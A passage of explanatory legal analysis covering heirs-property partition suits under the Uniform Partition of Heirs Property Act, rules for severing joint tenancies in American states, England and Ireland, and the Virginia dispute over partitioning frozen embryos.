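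North Carolina, where Presser studied Carteret County, has not adopted the Act. A House committee approved a bill in May 2025 and sent it to the Rules Committee, where it remained in September 2026, according to the UNC School of Government. LegiPlex's *North Carolina Senate Bill S317* shows no action on the Senate's version since March 2025.

Louisiana could not adopt the Act unchanged, because its law descends from French and Spanish law and has no tenancy in common. Its Civil Code calls shared ownership "ownership in indivision" and has its own rules for dividing or selling the property. The valuation and buyout provisions could work there, but legislators would have to rewrite the Act's definition of heirs property.

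### Partition suits in New York City

Bazile's study for the nonprofit Center for NYC Neighborhoods is one of the few attempts to count lawsuits over heirs property in a large city. Her team ran two searches of electronic court filings, covering periods that partly overlapped.

| | March to July 2024 | April to October 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Likely heirs property cases | 182 | 164 |
| Cases in Brooklyn | 97 | 74 |
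| Average per month | 36 | 23 |
| Cases per year at that rate | 437 | 281 |

Bazile estimates that people file about 350 such suits a year. This figure may come from adding the two searches, which together covered 12 months and found 346 cases. If so, it counts some cases from April to July twice and includes none from November to February. The longer search also found fewer cases, so the team probably used different criteria each time. A range of 280 to 440 suits a year fits the data better than a single figure.

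The properties in the first search were worth $1,140,881 on average and $201.9 million in total, so the team apparently had values for only 177 of the 182. At that average, 350 suits a year would involve about $400 million of property, which is Bazile's conservative estimate of the value at risk. Her higher estimate, nearly $4 billion, would require about 3,500 properties a year at the same average. It is based on her view that only a small percentage of heirs property problems reach court.

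Neither estimate measures what families lose. If a $1.14 million house sells for its full value, the heirs lose the house but receive most of the sale price.

In the second search, the team flagged 23 of the 164 cases, or 14 percent, as likely predatory by looking for parties with company markers such as "LLC" and "Inc." in their names. This method misses investors who buy in their own names, and it can include a company that paid a fair price. In a common pattern, a company buys one heir's share, says it can't reach an agreement with the others and asks for a sale.

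Most of the other 141 cases were probably disputes between individuals, often relatives, for whom a sale can be just as unwelcome. When Rhode Island's legislators considered the Act, a law student, Isiah DiPina, told them how his family had lost his uncle's house. It had no mortgage and had been in the family for nearly 40 years, but the relatives could not agree on who should own it. DiPina thought the Act would have let his father buy out his siblings at an appraised price.

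Bazile's figures cannot show whether New York's law reduced such sales, because she has no comparable count from before the state adopted it in December 2019. She recommends a statewide study of every partition suit since then. Newer suits should be easier to count, because since 2025 the courts have required plaintiffs to label them as partition suits.

### New York's extra protections

New York's legislators changed the Act to suit city houses better than farms. Their version also covers inherited, co-owned property in which an heir lives, even if relatives own too little of it to meet the 20 percent tests. If several co-owners want to buy, heirs who live in the home have priority over those who live elsewhere.

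The judge must also hold a settlement conference, which the legislators modeled on those New York uses in foreclosure cases. The co-owners have to negotiate in good faith and can consider how an investor got a share and what the home means to the heirs. They might agree on a buyout, a division, a sale through a broker or a contract to keep sharing the house.

Bazile reports that the conferences had limited success at first. Judges were unsure how to apply the new law, and investors made so much on some homes that they could afford to lose others.

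The Act's full-price buyout may even have helped investors. A quarter share of an average house in Bazile's sample is worth about $285,000. If an investor buys that share from an heir for $100,000 and the other heirs then buy it at the court's price, the investor makes $185,000 before legal fees, far more than on a small share of a farm.

In 2024, New York went further. An investor who buys a share of heirs property from an heir can no longer start a partition suit. The other heirs also have a right of first refusal, so they can buy the share on the investor's terms. In the example, they would pay $100,000 instead of $285,000. This makes the share more affordable than a fair valuation does, but the selling heir still gets a low price. It also works only if the other heirs hear about the offer in time and can raise the $100,000.

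The duty to negotiate can protect an heir who could never afford a buyout. In *Laurelton Estates v. Prince*, a company had bought 75 percent of a house from heirs of its original owner, and Prince owned the rest. The company had paid $136,000 and then asked for $500,000, according to New York Appellate Digest's *Plaintiff, Who Had Purchased 75% of Real Property From the Heirs* (2025). An appeals court found that the company had not negotiated in good faith and upheld the dismissal of its suit (discussed in Cadwalader's *You Can't Always Get What You Want*). Under the standard Act, Prince would have had to buy three quarters of the house at full value or risk a sale. The dismissal removed that threat but left Prince co-owning the house with the company.

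### Which owners the courts protect

New York's courts have applied the Act to family disputes that involve no investor. In *Williams v Williams* (2026), the Appellate Division upheld a finding that one co-owner had shut the other out of an apartment and owed damages. Both had acquired their interests from their mother. The court held that the Act "unambiguously applies" and overrides the ordinary partition procedure, because the property had been a residence and the two had no agreement on partition, according to New York Appellate Digest (2026). The court sent the case back to the trial court to follow the Act.

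This is a sensible reading, because the Act's definition doesn't require an outsider. But the extra steps can delay a relative with a good reason to leave as well as an investor.

Courts have disagreed about whether property that families hold through trusts is heirs property. In April 2026, a trial judge in upstate New York ruled that three parcels held by family trustees were heirs property, and warned that excluding such trustees could cause harm in other cases (Auffredou, 2026). In August, an appeals court held in *Flouret v. Sagland* that property wholly owned by trusts and companies is not heirs property. Two brothers had owned the property themselves for more than 50 years before transferring it to them. According to New York Appellate Digest (2026), the court reasoned that sophisticated legal entities provide their own protection from predatory buyers.

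That reasoning suits brothers who had lawyers set up companies for them, but it is less convincing when a widow puts her house in a simple trust so that her children can avoid probate. The trust may not cover what happens if the children fall out, and under *Flouret* they could lose the Act's protection too.

Some owners invoke the Act only when a sale is close. In *Gelinas LLC v Hayes*, a suit brought by a company, Hummel (2024) considered a request to use the Act to halt the partition sale of a Bronx property.

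### Georgia, Alabama and Kentucky

*Examining the Efficacy of the Uniform Partition of Heirs' Property Act* tried to determine whether the Act had reduced the number of partition suits in Georgia and Alabama, and what effect it might have in Kentucky, where legislators had introduced it in 2021. The data did not allow a firm answer. The researchers examined appeals in Alabama and Kentucky, and trial court cases in seven of Georgia's 159 counties. Partition suits were a small share of the real estate cases in these records.

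The number of appeals is a poor guide to how many families lose land, because most people who lose a partition suit probably can't afford to appeal. A new statute also gives lawyers new questions to appeal, so appeals could increase while forced sales decline.

Even a complete count of suits might not show whether the Act has reduced unwanted sales. The Act offers heirs like Marcus a better price, so more of them might sue even as fewer families lose their land.

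Lawyers in Georgia and Alabama told the researchers that many other lawyers and judges may not know about the Act. The Act requires the judge to check whether it applies, but a judge who has never heard of it won't do so, and the family may not have a lawyer who can point out the mistake.

A more recent study of Georgia, especially Atlanta, is more favorable. In an April 2026 report, Michael Neal, Matthew Pruitt and John Walsh of the Urban Institute, a research organization, concluded that the state laws had "helped reduce forced sales", according to Accounting Today. People they interviewed thought investors now had less reason to buy a share and sue.

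The interviewees' explanation is plausible, since an investor who expects a buyout or a brokered sale can no longer count on buying the property cheaply at auction. But lawyers and advocates mostly see the families who find help, so their impressions aren't evidence of how many sales there would have been without the Act, or of what happened to families who never spoke to a lawyer.

### Can families afford the buyout?

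A chance to buy is little help to a relative with no money. *Wealthy and Legally Savvy* (2021), a law review note, argues that the Act treats the circumstances of wealthy, well-advised owners as the norm and does not fit most people who own heirs property. The criticism has some force because the drafters took many of the Act's rules from wealthy families' private agreements.

The problem is worse where property is expensive. If June had to buy a quarter of an average house in Bazile's New York sample, she would need $285,000. A 30-year loan at 7 percent would cost her about $1,900 a month, nearly half the pre-tax income of a household that earns $50,000 a year. In the three-state study, the average heirs parcel had an assessed land value of about $21,000, so a quarter would cost around $5,200. Assessed values can be well below market prices, and these exclude buildings, but many rural families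 could probably raise several times $5,200.

Loans are the most direct remedy. Bazile recommends flexible loans that heirs could use to buy one another's shares, pay overdue bills and clear the title. The federal government has provided $67 million for heirs property loans, according to the Center for Public Integrity. That is about $150 for each of the 444,172 parcels that Dobbs and Johnson Gaither found. Most of those families do not face a lawsuit, so those that do could borrow more, but the total would not buy many shares of city houses.

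The family also has to repay any loan. If June borrows against the house and then loses her job, she could lose her home to the lender instead of the investor.

Legal aid costs less per family. The Federal Home Loan Bank of Atlanta has pledged $1.5 million for a new clinic at Georgia State University, according to News From The States' *New law clinic in Georgia aims to keep owners of heirs' property*. Researchers at the Pew Charitable Trusts estimated that clearing title in a simple case in Philadelphia cost $9,198, including $4,444 in lawyers' fees. The $1.5 million would cover the lawyers' fees for about 340 such cases.

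Lawyers can make sure a judge applies the Act, challenge a low appraisal and help relatives write a sharing agreement before anyone sues. Prince kept the house because of a legal argument and did not have to buy anything. But if the law entitles a co-owner to a fair price and the family can't pay it, even a good lawyer may only be able to delay the sale.

*Examining the Efficacy* also raises the possibility of letting a majority of heirs make administrative decisions about the land. This could help a family prepare for a partition suit, though it would not prevent one. If the owners of Samuel's farm could rent out its 80 acres for $100 an acre per year, they would receive $8,000 a year, more than enough to buy a share like Marcus's for $5,000. One stubborn cousin can now make it hard to agree on such a lease. The majority would also need the power to keep some of the rent in a common fund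 instead of paying it all out.

How the law counts the majority matters. Clara's 20 grandchildren are most of the farm's 36 owners but hold only a quarter of the land. If each owner had one vote, they could lease the farm cheaply to one of themselves over the objections of relatives who own the other three quarters. Counting votes by share, as French law does for ordinary management, avoids this. But an investor who had bought more than half of the farm could still control it, so the law might also need to require the consent of some relatives.

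### What a causal study would need

The Initiative on Land, Housing & Property Rights, which Mitchell directs at Boston College, describes a long-standing "empirical vacuum" in the field. To learn whether the Act prevents unwanted sales, researchers would need trial court records from before and after its adoption, showing who asked for a sale, who opposed it, who ended up with the property and how the price compared with its market value. They would also need to follow suits that the parties settled or dropped, since a family may sell under pressure without a court order.

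They would then need a comparison with places that did not adopt the Act at the same time. This is easier because states adopted it in different years. *Present Enactment Status of the Uniform Partition of Heirs Property Act* lists Nevada in 2011, Georgia in 2012, Alabama in 2014 and South Carolina in 2016, among others.

Researchers might start with counties along the border between the Carolinas, because South Carolina has adopted the Act and North Carolina has not. Suppose unwanted sales fell from 100 a year to 60 in South Carolina's border counties after 2016, and from 100 to 80 in neighboring North Carolina counties. The estimated effect of the Act would be the difference between the two declines, or 20 fewer sales a year. This assumes that sales in the two groups of counties would have followed similar trends without the Act, which researchers could partly check by comparing them over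 several years before 2016. They could also look at partition suits over property the Act does not cover, such as houses bought by unmarried couples. If those sales fell just as much, the Act probably did not cause the decline.

The Act's effect would be hard to detect because there are so few cases. Bazile's 23 flagged cases in seven months amount to about 39 a year in a city of more than eight million people. If suits occur independently, the yearly total could easily vary between about 27 and 52 by chance alone, so even a fall of a quarter might not reflect the Act. Researchers would have to combine data from many counties and years to detect an effect.

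A study would also have to check whether investors switched to other methods. People interviewed for the Urban Institute's report described investors who offer to file probate papers for one heir and then falsely claim there are no other heirs. Counts of partition sales leave out homes lost this way, so a fall in partition sales could partly reflect a rise in this kind of fraud.

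## Can one joint tenant end the right of survivorship alone?

In most American states, and in England and Wales, a joint tenant can end the right of survivorship by severing the joint tenancy without the co-owner's consent. In many states she doesn't have to tell the co-owner. Courts disagree mainly about how she has to sever. For example, a deed from the owner to herself can be enough in California but not in Pennsylvania.

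If Paul and Nora own their house as joint tenants and Nora severs the joint tenancy, Paul loses his chance of getting her half, which may seem harsh if he expects to outlive her. Judges answer that he never had more than a chance. In *Taylor v. Canterbury* (2004), the Colorado Supreme Court majority described survivorship as an expectancy that becomes a right only if one owner outlives the other while the joint tenancy still exists. Nora also loses her chance of getting Paul's half.

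### Transfers to an outsider and the straw man

The traditional test is whether the owner has destroyed one of the four unities. Suppose Nora and Paul received the house by a single deed in 2010, and Nora deeds her share to her friend Omar in 2026. Omar and Paul now hold under different deeds with different dates, so the unities of title and time are gone and the two are tenants in common.

If Omar deeds the share back to Nora that afternoon, the joint tenancy does not revive, because she now holds under Omar's deed while Paul still holds under the one from 2010. She has the same half share she had that morning, but as a tenant in common. Lawyers call Omar a straw man, a person who takes title briefly so that the real owner can do something the law doesn't let her do directly.

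A joint tenant could not deed her share to herself because of the way people transferred land in medieval England. The old owner usually stood on the land and handed the new owner a twig or a lump of earth, a ceremony called livery of seisin. This required two people, as the California Court of Appeal explained in *Riddle v. Harmon* (1980).

The straw man can be someone the owner trusts. *Riddle* describes an earlier case, *Burke v. Stevens*, in which a wife's lawyer deeded her share to an associate in his office, who deeded it back the next day. In another case, Mrs. Reiss transferred title to her son as trustee, and he promised to return it whenever she asked. California courts upheld both severances.

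### Mortgages, leases, sale contracts and lawsuits

The same test produces odd results when an owner does less than give the share away. Whether a mortgage by one joint tenant severs the joint tenancy depends on how the state classifies mortgages. In a "title theory" state, the borrower transfers legal title to the lender until the loan is repaid, which breaks the unity of title. In a "lien theory" state such as Colorado, the lender gets only a claim against the property, so the joint tenancy survives unless the lender forecloses. Pennsylvania courts have treated a mortgage by one owner as a severance since 1806.

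Tilly and Hetrick (2015), in *North Carolina's Reincarnated Joint Tenancy*, describe a mother, daughter and son-in-law who received a home as joint tenants. The mother alone signed the mortgage at the same meeting. After she died several years later, the state's Court of Appeals held that she had severed the joint tenancy by signing the mortgage. A half interest therefore stayed in her estate instead of passing to the younger couple, which was probably the opposite of what the family wanted. Legislators later amended the statute, but Tilly and Hetrick call the new wording practically indecipherable.

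A lease traditionally does not sever a joint tenancy, because the owner who grants it keeps her title. In *Tenhet v. Boswell* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that one joint tenant's lease ended when that joint tenant died. If Nora leased her interest in the house for ten years and died after one year, Paul would own everything and the renter would have no right to stay.

A contract to sell is more likely to sever. Many courts treat the buyer as the owner "in equity" from signing, while the seller keeps legal title until the sale is complete. On that basis, a Pennsylvania court held in 1976 that a joint tenant severed the joint tenancy by signing a contract to sell to an outsider. Severance protects the buyer, who would otherwise lose the bargain if the seller died before completion.

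Severance makes less sense when both owners sign a contract to sell the whole house. Some courts have still found that such a contract severs the joint tenancy, so Nora and Paul could lose their survivorship rights through a sale that later collapses. A Nebraska statute avoids this by providing that a document signed by all the joint tenants does not sever the tenancy unless it expressly says so. In Wisconsin, survivorship carries over to the money from the sale unless the owners agree otherwise.

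Courts that look at intent instead of the unities can also have trouble with contracts. In a 1979 Arizona case, a divorcing couple agreed to sell their property and share the proceeds, but did not mention survivorship. The husband died before they put the property on the market. The court held that the agreement was inconsistent with survivorship and had severed the joint tenancy. That is a reasonable guess about what the couple wanted, but they could have settled the question by addressing survivorship in the agreement.

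An unfinished partition suit almost never severs a joint tenancy, even though few acts show more clearly that an owner wants to end the sharing. The usual explanation is that the owner can still drop the suit. Helmholz (1998), in *Realism and Formalism in the Severance of Joint Tenancies*, found this unconvincing when the owner had plainly not changed her mind but had died before the suit ended. He offers a simpler reason, in a passage that McCaffery quotes, that nobody gets the result of a lawsuit just by asking for it.

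### Deeds to oneself in California and Colorado

Frances Riddle's lawyer told her that her husband would take all of their property if she died first. This upset her, so the lawyer drew up a will disposing of her half and a deed from Riddle to herself, whose stated purpose was to end the joint tenancy. She signed both on 8 December 1975 and died 20 days later.

The trial judge gave the property to her husband. The California Court of Appeal reversed, rejecting a 1968 decision that had required a straw man. Riddle could have severed by several roundabout methods, and the court saw no reason to stop her from doing it directly. It added that its decision gave joint tenants no new power, since each could already destroy survivorship by transferring their interest to someone else.

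*Taylor* concerned a 666-acre ranch. Terrell Taylor owned it alone until 1991, when he deeded it to himself and Lucy Canterbury as joint tenants. In 1997 he signed another deed, this time to the two of them as tenants in common, and recorded it with the county the same day. He died in 1999. The lower courts gave Canterbury the whole ranch, but the Colorado Supreme Court held that Taylor's estate owned half.

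The majority called the parties' intent the "polestar" of joint tenancy law. Colorado already let an owner create a joint tenancy by a deed to himself and someone else, and had abolished livery of seisin. The majority therefore concluded that the reasons for requiring a straw man had disappeared.

Justice Coats dissented. He denied that a transfer to a straw man was a pretence, because the owner gave up her share and might not get it back. In his view, a joint tenant who wanted to defeat the other's survivorship therefore had to take a risk. In practice the risk is tiny, since owners choose a straw man who will return the share, and it is hard to see how the risk helps the co-owner. Coats was more persuasive when he pointed out that nearly all the states that had dropped the straw man requirement had some rule about recording the deed, so the co-owner could at least find out.

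Colorado's legislature later kept the result of *Taylor* but not all of its reasoning. *Joint tenancy expressed in instrument*, in the Colorado Revised Statutes, keeps the four unities as part of the state's law, with exceptions. One exception lets a joint tenant sever by a deed to himself, which takes effect when he records it. Nebraska's legislature acted faster, allowing deeds to oneself in 1980, a year after the state's supreme court refused to accept one.

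### *Grant v. Grant*

In 1996, Ruth Grant acquired a property in Murrysville, Pennsylvania, and deeded it to herself and her son Louis as joint tenants. His home was on the land. Louis later alleged that she had persuaded him to share ownership to avoid problems with future girlfriends or wives, and that she had never paid any of the mortgage, taxes or bills.

The two fell out, and in 2020 she sued him for partition. In November 2021, while the suit was pending, she signed a quitclaim deed from herself to herself. A quitclaim deed transfers whatever interest the signer has, without guaranteeing that the signer has any. Her deed stated that its purpose was to sever the joint tenancy. She died in May 2022 and left her entire estate to her daughters.

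In August 2025 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that Ruth's deed had not severed the joint tenancy, so Louis owned the whole property. If the deed had worked, the daughters would have inherited half. To sever a joint tenancy in Pennsylvania, a joint tenant must do something she cannot take back. Justice McCaffery reasoned that Ruth could still change her mind, because her deed had left all four unities unchanged.

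This part of the argument is circular. If the court had given the deed effect, Ruth and her son would have become tenants in common. McCaffery himself explains that one tenant in common cannot create a joint tenancy alone, so Ruth would have needed her son's help to restore it. She could have undone the deed alone only if it had no effect to begin with.

The court's practical reasons for its rule deserve more weight. One is certainty. People dislike thinking about their own deaths and often leave little evidence of what they wanted, so a test based on intent encourages lawsuits after one owner has died. A transfer to a third party is easy to identify and unlikely to be an accident.

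That is a good argument against the kind of guesswork in the Arizona divorce case, but a weaker one against Ruth's deed, which plainly stated its purpose. McCaffery conceded that her intent was clear but wanted a rule that would work in other cases. A rule that accepted only signed deeds that expressly state their purpose would be about as easy to apply as one that requires a straw man.

McCaffery also thought the traditional rule gave the other joint tenant more protection, since many people rely on survivorship to avoid probate. But Ruth could have used a straw man to end Louis's survivorship right without telling him.

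Another reason was the risk of fraud. If an owner has to use a straw man, at least one other person knows about the severance. McCaffery described this protection as modest, and *Burke* illustrates the point, since the straw man there worked in the office of the wife's own lawyer. Ruth's severance was not secret, because she had recorded her deed.

The court added that the intent-based approach is inconsistent. If only intent mattered, Ruth's partition suit should have severed the joint tenancy, but even states that accept deeds to oneself do not treat filing for partition as severance. The court is right about this, and it shows that no court relies on intent alone. But the difference between a deed and a lawsuit matters here, because a plaintiff is asking a judge to act and can withdraw the request, while someone who signs and records a deed has done everything she needs to do.

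Finally, McCaffery wrote that a deed to oneself is as much a legal fiction as a transfer to a straw man, so the court might as well keep the fiction that lawyers already understood. Singer (2026), in *Pennsylvania does not allow joint tenants to sever the right of survivorship*, observes that the court was not convinced the extra cost and trouble of using a straw man were unreasonable. They are small for an owner with a careful lawyer, but other owners may not know that a deed to oneself is not enough. If the Murrysville property was worth $400,000, the lack of a second deed cost Ruth's daughters $200,000.

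Ruth's estate argued that if an owner can create a joint tenancy by a deed to himself and another person, as Pennsylvania has allowed since 1949, he should be able to end one in a similar way. McCaffery replied that creating a joint tenancy gives people a right of survivorship, while severing it takes that right away. The difference is real, but severing the tenancy through a straw man takes away the same right.

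Under the traditional test, Ruth tried to sever the Grants' joint tenancy and could not, while the mother in North Carolina severed hers without meaning to. Tilly and Hetrick argue that severance should depend on whether an owner has expressed an intent to sever. That rule would probably have given both mothers what they wanted. Its main danger is that an owner could express that intent in a document nobody else ever sees.

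### The hidden deed

Fetters (1986) drew attention to this danger in *An Invitation to Commit Fraud*, and judges and textbook writers have since repeated versions of the example. Suppose Victor and Elaine are married and own a house as joint tenants. Victor secretly signs a deed that severs the joint tenancy and locks it in a safe-deposit box with a will leaving his half to a daughter from an earlier marriage. If he dies first, his daughter finds the deed and claims half the house. If Elaine dies first, he destroys the deed and keeps the whole house as the surviving joint tenant.

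The table shows what each spouse and that spouse's heirs receive in total. The averages assume that Victor and Elaine are equally likely to die first.

| | Victor dies first | Elaine dies first | Victor's average | Elaine's average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Joint tenancy continues | Victor $0, Elaine $400,000 | Victor $400,000, Elaine $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Victor severs openly | $200,000 each | $200,000 each | $200,000 | $200,000 |
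| Victor hides the deed | $200,000 each | Victor $400,000, Elaine $0 | $300,000 | $100,000 |

An open severance removes the gamble for both of them. With the hidden deed, Victor can still win the gamble but can no longer lose it. He gains $100,000 on average, and Elaine loses the same amount.

The scheme is worth more if Elaine is likely to die first. If *p* is the chance of that, Victor's side can expect:

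$200,000 + *p* × $200,000

If Elaine is seriously ill and *p* is 80 percent, his side can expect $360,000 and hers $40,000. His advantage disappears if she has also hidden a deed, because the heirs of whoever dies first can then find that person's deed, and each side gets $200,000.

Nobody knows how often people do this, because a successful scheme leaves no evidence. Courts mostly see hidden deeds whose signers died first, and some of those signers had no plan to cheat. In *Burke*, the wife wanted her half of a 60-acre orange grove to go to her children from a former marriage. Her husband argued that she would have concealed the severance if he had died first. *Memorandum 84-76* (Murphy, 1984), a paper for the California Law Revision Commission, reports that the court called this "pure guess".

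The ordinary law of deeds prevents some of these schemes. A deed takes effect only when the signer delivers it, which means showing an intention to be bound immediately. *Unilateral Severance of Joint Tenancies* (Woods, 2007) describes an Ontario case in which a husband gave his lawyer a deed but asked him not to register it until after his death. The court found no clear proof that the husband had meant the deed to bind him at once, so the deed did not sever the joint tenancy.

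Delivery can also make a deed effective without the co-owner's knowledge. In *Reicherter v. McCauley* (Kansas Court of Appeals, 2012), cousins Richard and Douglas owned an 80-acre farm as joint tenants. While living in a care facility, Richard signed a deed to himself and gave it to his lawyer to record. The lawyer mailed it four days later. Richard died on 28 December 2009, and the county recorded the deed the next day. Douglas learned of the deed only after Richard's death, but the court held that Richard had severed the joint tenancy when he gave the deed to his lawyer.

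The different results depended on what each man had told his lawyer. Relying on those instructions is a weak safeguard against fraud, since Victor could give the right ones in writing and quietly cancel them later. Woods also explains how an owner can get much the same benefit openly, at least under the older Irish law she discusses. He can make a deed that gives his share to his daughter only if he dies before his co-owner, and deliver it to her immediately, but he cannot then change his mind.

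### Recording rules

California responded by requiring a public record of the severance. A 1984 severance bill containing this requirement passed the state Assembly 71 to 0. The Senate removed the requirement at the request of the State Bar's lobbying office, although the Bar's own estate planning section supported it. Legislators restored it in 1985.

Under *Section 683.2* of the California Civil Code (2024), one joint tenant's severance does not end the other's survivorship right unless the severing owner records the document before dying. But if the owner signs it before a notary no more than three days before dying, someone can still record it up to seven days after the death. This exception gives dying owners extra time, the opposite of the ban on severance in the last three days of life that Tilly and Hetrick describe.

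The California Court of Appeal has enforced the deadlines. In *Dorn v. Solomon* (1997), a wife's severance failed because a trustee recorded her deed a month after her death. In *Estate of England* (1991), an unrecorded will also failed to sever the joint tenancy.

The rule defeats Victor's plan. If he leaves the deed in the box, it will be useless to his daughter unless he signed it in the last three days of his life. If he records it, he can't conceal it when Elaine dies. He also can't avoid the rule by deeding his interest to a straw man, because it covers those deeds too.

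Under Colorado's statute, a deed to oneself severs the joint tenancy only when it is recorded, but the statute preserves other methods that courts had already accepted. In *Carmack v. Place* (1975), the Colorado Supreme Court held that a deed one joint tenant had signed and delivered severed the tenancy, even though nobody recorded it until after he died. An owner who uses a straw man may therefore still be able to keep the severance secret.

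Even if Victor records his deed, Elaine may not find out, because few people check the land records for their own home. This matters because many spouses leave everything to each other. Suppose Elaine never learns of the deed and her will leaves all she owns to Victor. If he dies first, his daughter gets $200,000. If Elaine dies first, he gets her half under her will and has the whole $400,000. His side can again expect $300,000, without his hiding or destroying anything.

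If Elaine knew of the severance, she could leave her half to someone else. The California Federation of Business and Professional Women's Clubs asked for a rule requiring the severing owner to notify the other. The Law Revision Commission refused, according to Murphy, because a letter does not appear in the land records, and a later buyer could not easily tell whether the severance was valid. It also did not want the other owner to interfere. Tilly and Hetrick think a severance should require both recording and actual notice. The Commission's concern about proof is reasonable, but a state could address most of it by requiring the owner to record proof of mailing with the deed.

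### Written notice in England and Wales

English law relies on notice instead of recording. Under section 36(2) of the *Law of Property Act 1925*, a joint tenant can sever by giving the other joint tenants written notice that she wants to do so. She does not need a deed, a straw man or their consent.

The notice changes only who benefits from the house. English law separates the legal title, which allows its holders to sell or mortgage, from the beneficial interest, which is the right to the property's value. Co-owners can hold the legal title only as joint tenants, and nobody can sever that joint tenancy. If Nora severs the beneficial joint tenancy and Paul then dies, she becomes the sole legal owner but holds half the value on trust for Lena.

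A notice of severance counts as served if someone leaves it at the other owner's last known home, even if that owner never reads it. This rule decided *Kinch v Bullard*, reported in 1999. According to Estates Gazette's *Kinch and another v Bullard and others*, Mrs. Johnson was terminally ill and seeking a divorce, and she did not want her husband to take the whole of their house when she died. In August 1995 her solicitors posted the notice to him at the house, where they both still lived.

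That weekend Mr. Johnson had a serious heart attack. Mrs. Johnson now seemed likely to outlive him, in which case survivorship would help her. When the notice came through the letter box, she picked it up and destroyed it. He died on 15 August, and she died the following January.

Mr. Justice Neuberger held that she had severed the joint tenancy anyway. The postman had delivered the notice on her behalf, and she could not undo that by changing her mind. Half the value of the house therefore belonged to her husband's estate. The judge thought she might have been able to withdraw the notice by telling her husband before it arrived, but he did not have to decide this.

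The decision stopped Mrs. Johnson from doing what Victor planned to do, but only because her solicitors had a record of the notice. On the facts the judge assumed, Mr. Johnson never knew about the notice and had no chance to make a new will. A rule that lets one spouse serve notice on the other by delivering it to their shared home is therefore less protective than it sounds.

The 1925 Act also preserves older methods of severance. The judge in *Williams v Hensman* (1861) listed them, and courts elsewhere in the Commonwealth still quote the list, as a British Columbia court did in 2008 (see Alexi's *How does a joint tenancy in common work?*). A joint tenant can sever by dealing with her own share, for example by selling it. All the owners can also sever by agreement, or by behaving towards each other in a way that shows they all regard their shares as separate. Kubiak (2022) thinks written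 notice is perhaps the most common method today.

Severance by behavior helps families who never sent a notice, but it brings back the uncertainty that worried the court in *Grant*. Irwin Mitchell's *Joint Tenancies Vs Tenants In Common* describes a couple, John and Angela, who made matching wills and spoke of "my share" of their property. The judge held that this had severed the joint tenancy, so Angela's half went equally to their four sons. John's later will gave 75 percent of his estate to one son and 25 percent to the other three.

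Without severance, John would have owned the whole property after Angela's death, and the favored son would have received 75 percent of it. With severance, that son received 50 percent, and each of his brothers received about 17 percent instead of 8. The difference depended on how a judge interpreted two wills and a common phrase.

### Where survivorship is unbreakable

Married couples in many states can hold property in a tenancy by the entirety, which gives them a right of survivorship that neither spouse can end alone. Other co-owners can ask a lawyer to draft a deed that gives the property to both of them for their lives and then to whichever of them survives. Because the deed itself grants the survivor's right, a transfer by one owner cannot remove it.

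In a few states, ordinary wording creates a right of survivorship that one owner cannot end alone. In Michigan, a deed to two people as joint tenants that expressly mentions survivorship gives them shared life interests, and the survivor takes the whole property. Words that would create a severable joint tenancy in Pennsylvania can therefore bind the owners for life in Michigan. Oregon has a similar rule by statute. Alabama recognizes both destructible and indestructible forms, and *Indestructible Survivorship or Destructible Survivorship* compares them for lawyers advising clients.

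Ohio's "survivorship tenancy" lets an owner sell their interest without ending the other owners' right of survivorship. If Nora and Paul owned an Ohio house in this form and Paul sold his interest, the buyer would keep it only if Paul outlived Nora. If Paul died first, Nora would own the whole house and the buyer would have nothing, so few people would pay close to $200,000 for Paul's interest.

California takes a middle position. Its statute does not authorize a severance that breaks the joint tenants' written agreement not to sever, but it still protects a buyer or lender who pays for an interest in good faith without knowing about the agreement.

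Ireland went further and generally required the other owners' consent to severance. In 2004, its Law Reform Commission recommended barring joint tenants from severing alone. The Commission thought that severing alone unjustly took away the other owner's chance of becoming sole owner and went against the principle that people should keep their agreements. Legislation in 2009 made a joint tenant's transfer void without the others' written consent, unless a court dispenses with that consent.

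Woods, who supported the change while it was still a bill, was especially concerned about family homes. If Victor severs the joint tenancy and then dies, his daughter owns half of the house where Elaine lives and can ask a court to order its sale. John Mee, an Irish law professor, preferred to keep severance but require notice. Woods accepted that notice would help, since Elaine could then make a will, but it would not stop a later sale.

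This is a serious objection to easy severance, at least between spouses, but it applies less well to a parent and adult child who have fallen out. Under an unbreakable arrangement, Ruth Grant could not have used any kind of deed to leave half the property to her daughters unless Louis agreed or a court intervened.

Woods also describes a proposal by an American writer, Carrozzo, that would protect both the survivor and the other owner's heirs. Each owner could leave half the house by will, but the survivor would have the right to live in all of it for life. Elaine could stay in her home, and Victor's daughter would eventually get her $200,000 share, though she might have to wait decades and would probably have to trust Elaine to maintain the house.

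## What if the shared thing cannot be cut, or can be copied?

Partition works well for land because a court can usually draw a boundary or find a buyer. Some other things people own together can't be sensibly divided and have no market. Several people can make full use of still others, such as inventions, at the same time, so the owners may have less need of a court.

### The Heidemann embryos

Honeyhline and Jason Heidemann began fertility treatment at a Virginia clinic in 2015 and signed a form agreeing to own any stored embryos jointly. Their third round produced four embryos. Doctors implanted two, the couple had a daughter, and the clinic kept the other two frozen.

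The Heidemanns divorced in 2018. Their settlement left the embryos in storage, at shared cost, until the two agreed what to do or a court decided. Chemotherapy had left Ms. Heidemann infertile, and in 2019 she asked to use the embryos to have more children. Her former husband refused. The divorce court no longer had power to distribute the couple's property, so she sued for partition, asking for both embryos or, failing that, one.

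Virginia has a partition statute for "goods or chattels", meaning movable property. If a court cannot divide the goods equally, it may sell them and divide the money. Judge Richard Gardiner of the Fairfax County Circuit Court first dismissed Honeyhline Heidemann's suit against Jason Heidemann because he thought the statute covered only goods on land that a court was already partitioning. He changed his mind two months later in *Heidemann v. Heidemann* (2023). The 1849 version of the statute had applied to "slaves, goods or chattels", and Virginia law by then treated enslaved people as personal property separate from land, so Gardiner concluded that goods did not have to be on the land either.

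He also found that a federal ban on selling fetal tissue did not cover frozen embryos. Since he knew of no other law against selling them, he thought they could be valued and sold, and could therefore count as goods.

Barakat (2023), in *Judge's use of slavery law to rule that frozen embryos are 'chattel'*, reported scathing criticism of the ruling. Even apart from its offensiveness, the history of slavery law only helped Judge Gardiner decide whether the goods had to be on land, and gave him little reason to treat embryos as goods. Even if no law bans selling something, a court may not be able to find a price or a buyer for it.

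Ms. Heidemann dropped that suit and filed another, which a different judge, Dontae Bugg, dismissed after a trial. In *Honeyhline Heidemann v. Jason Heidemann* (Fairfax County Circuit Court, 2025), he rejected the reliance on a law from before the abolition of slavery and explained why neither division nor sale would work.

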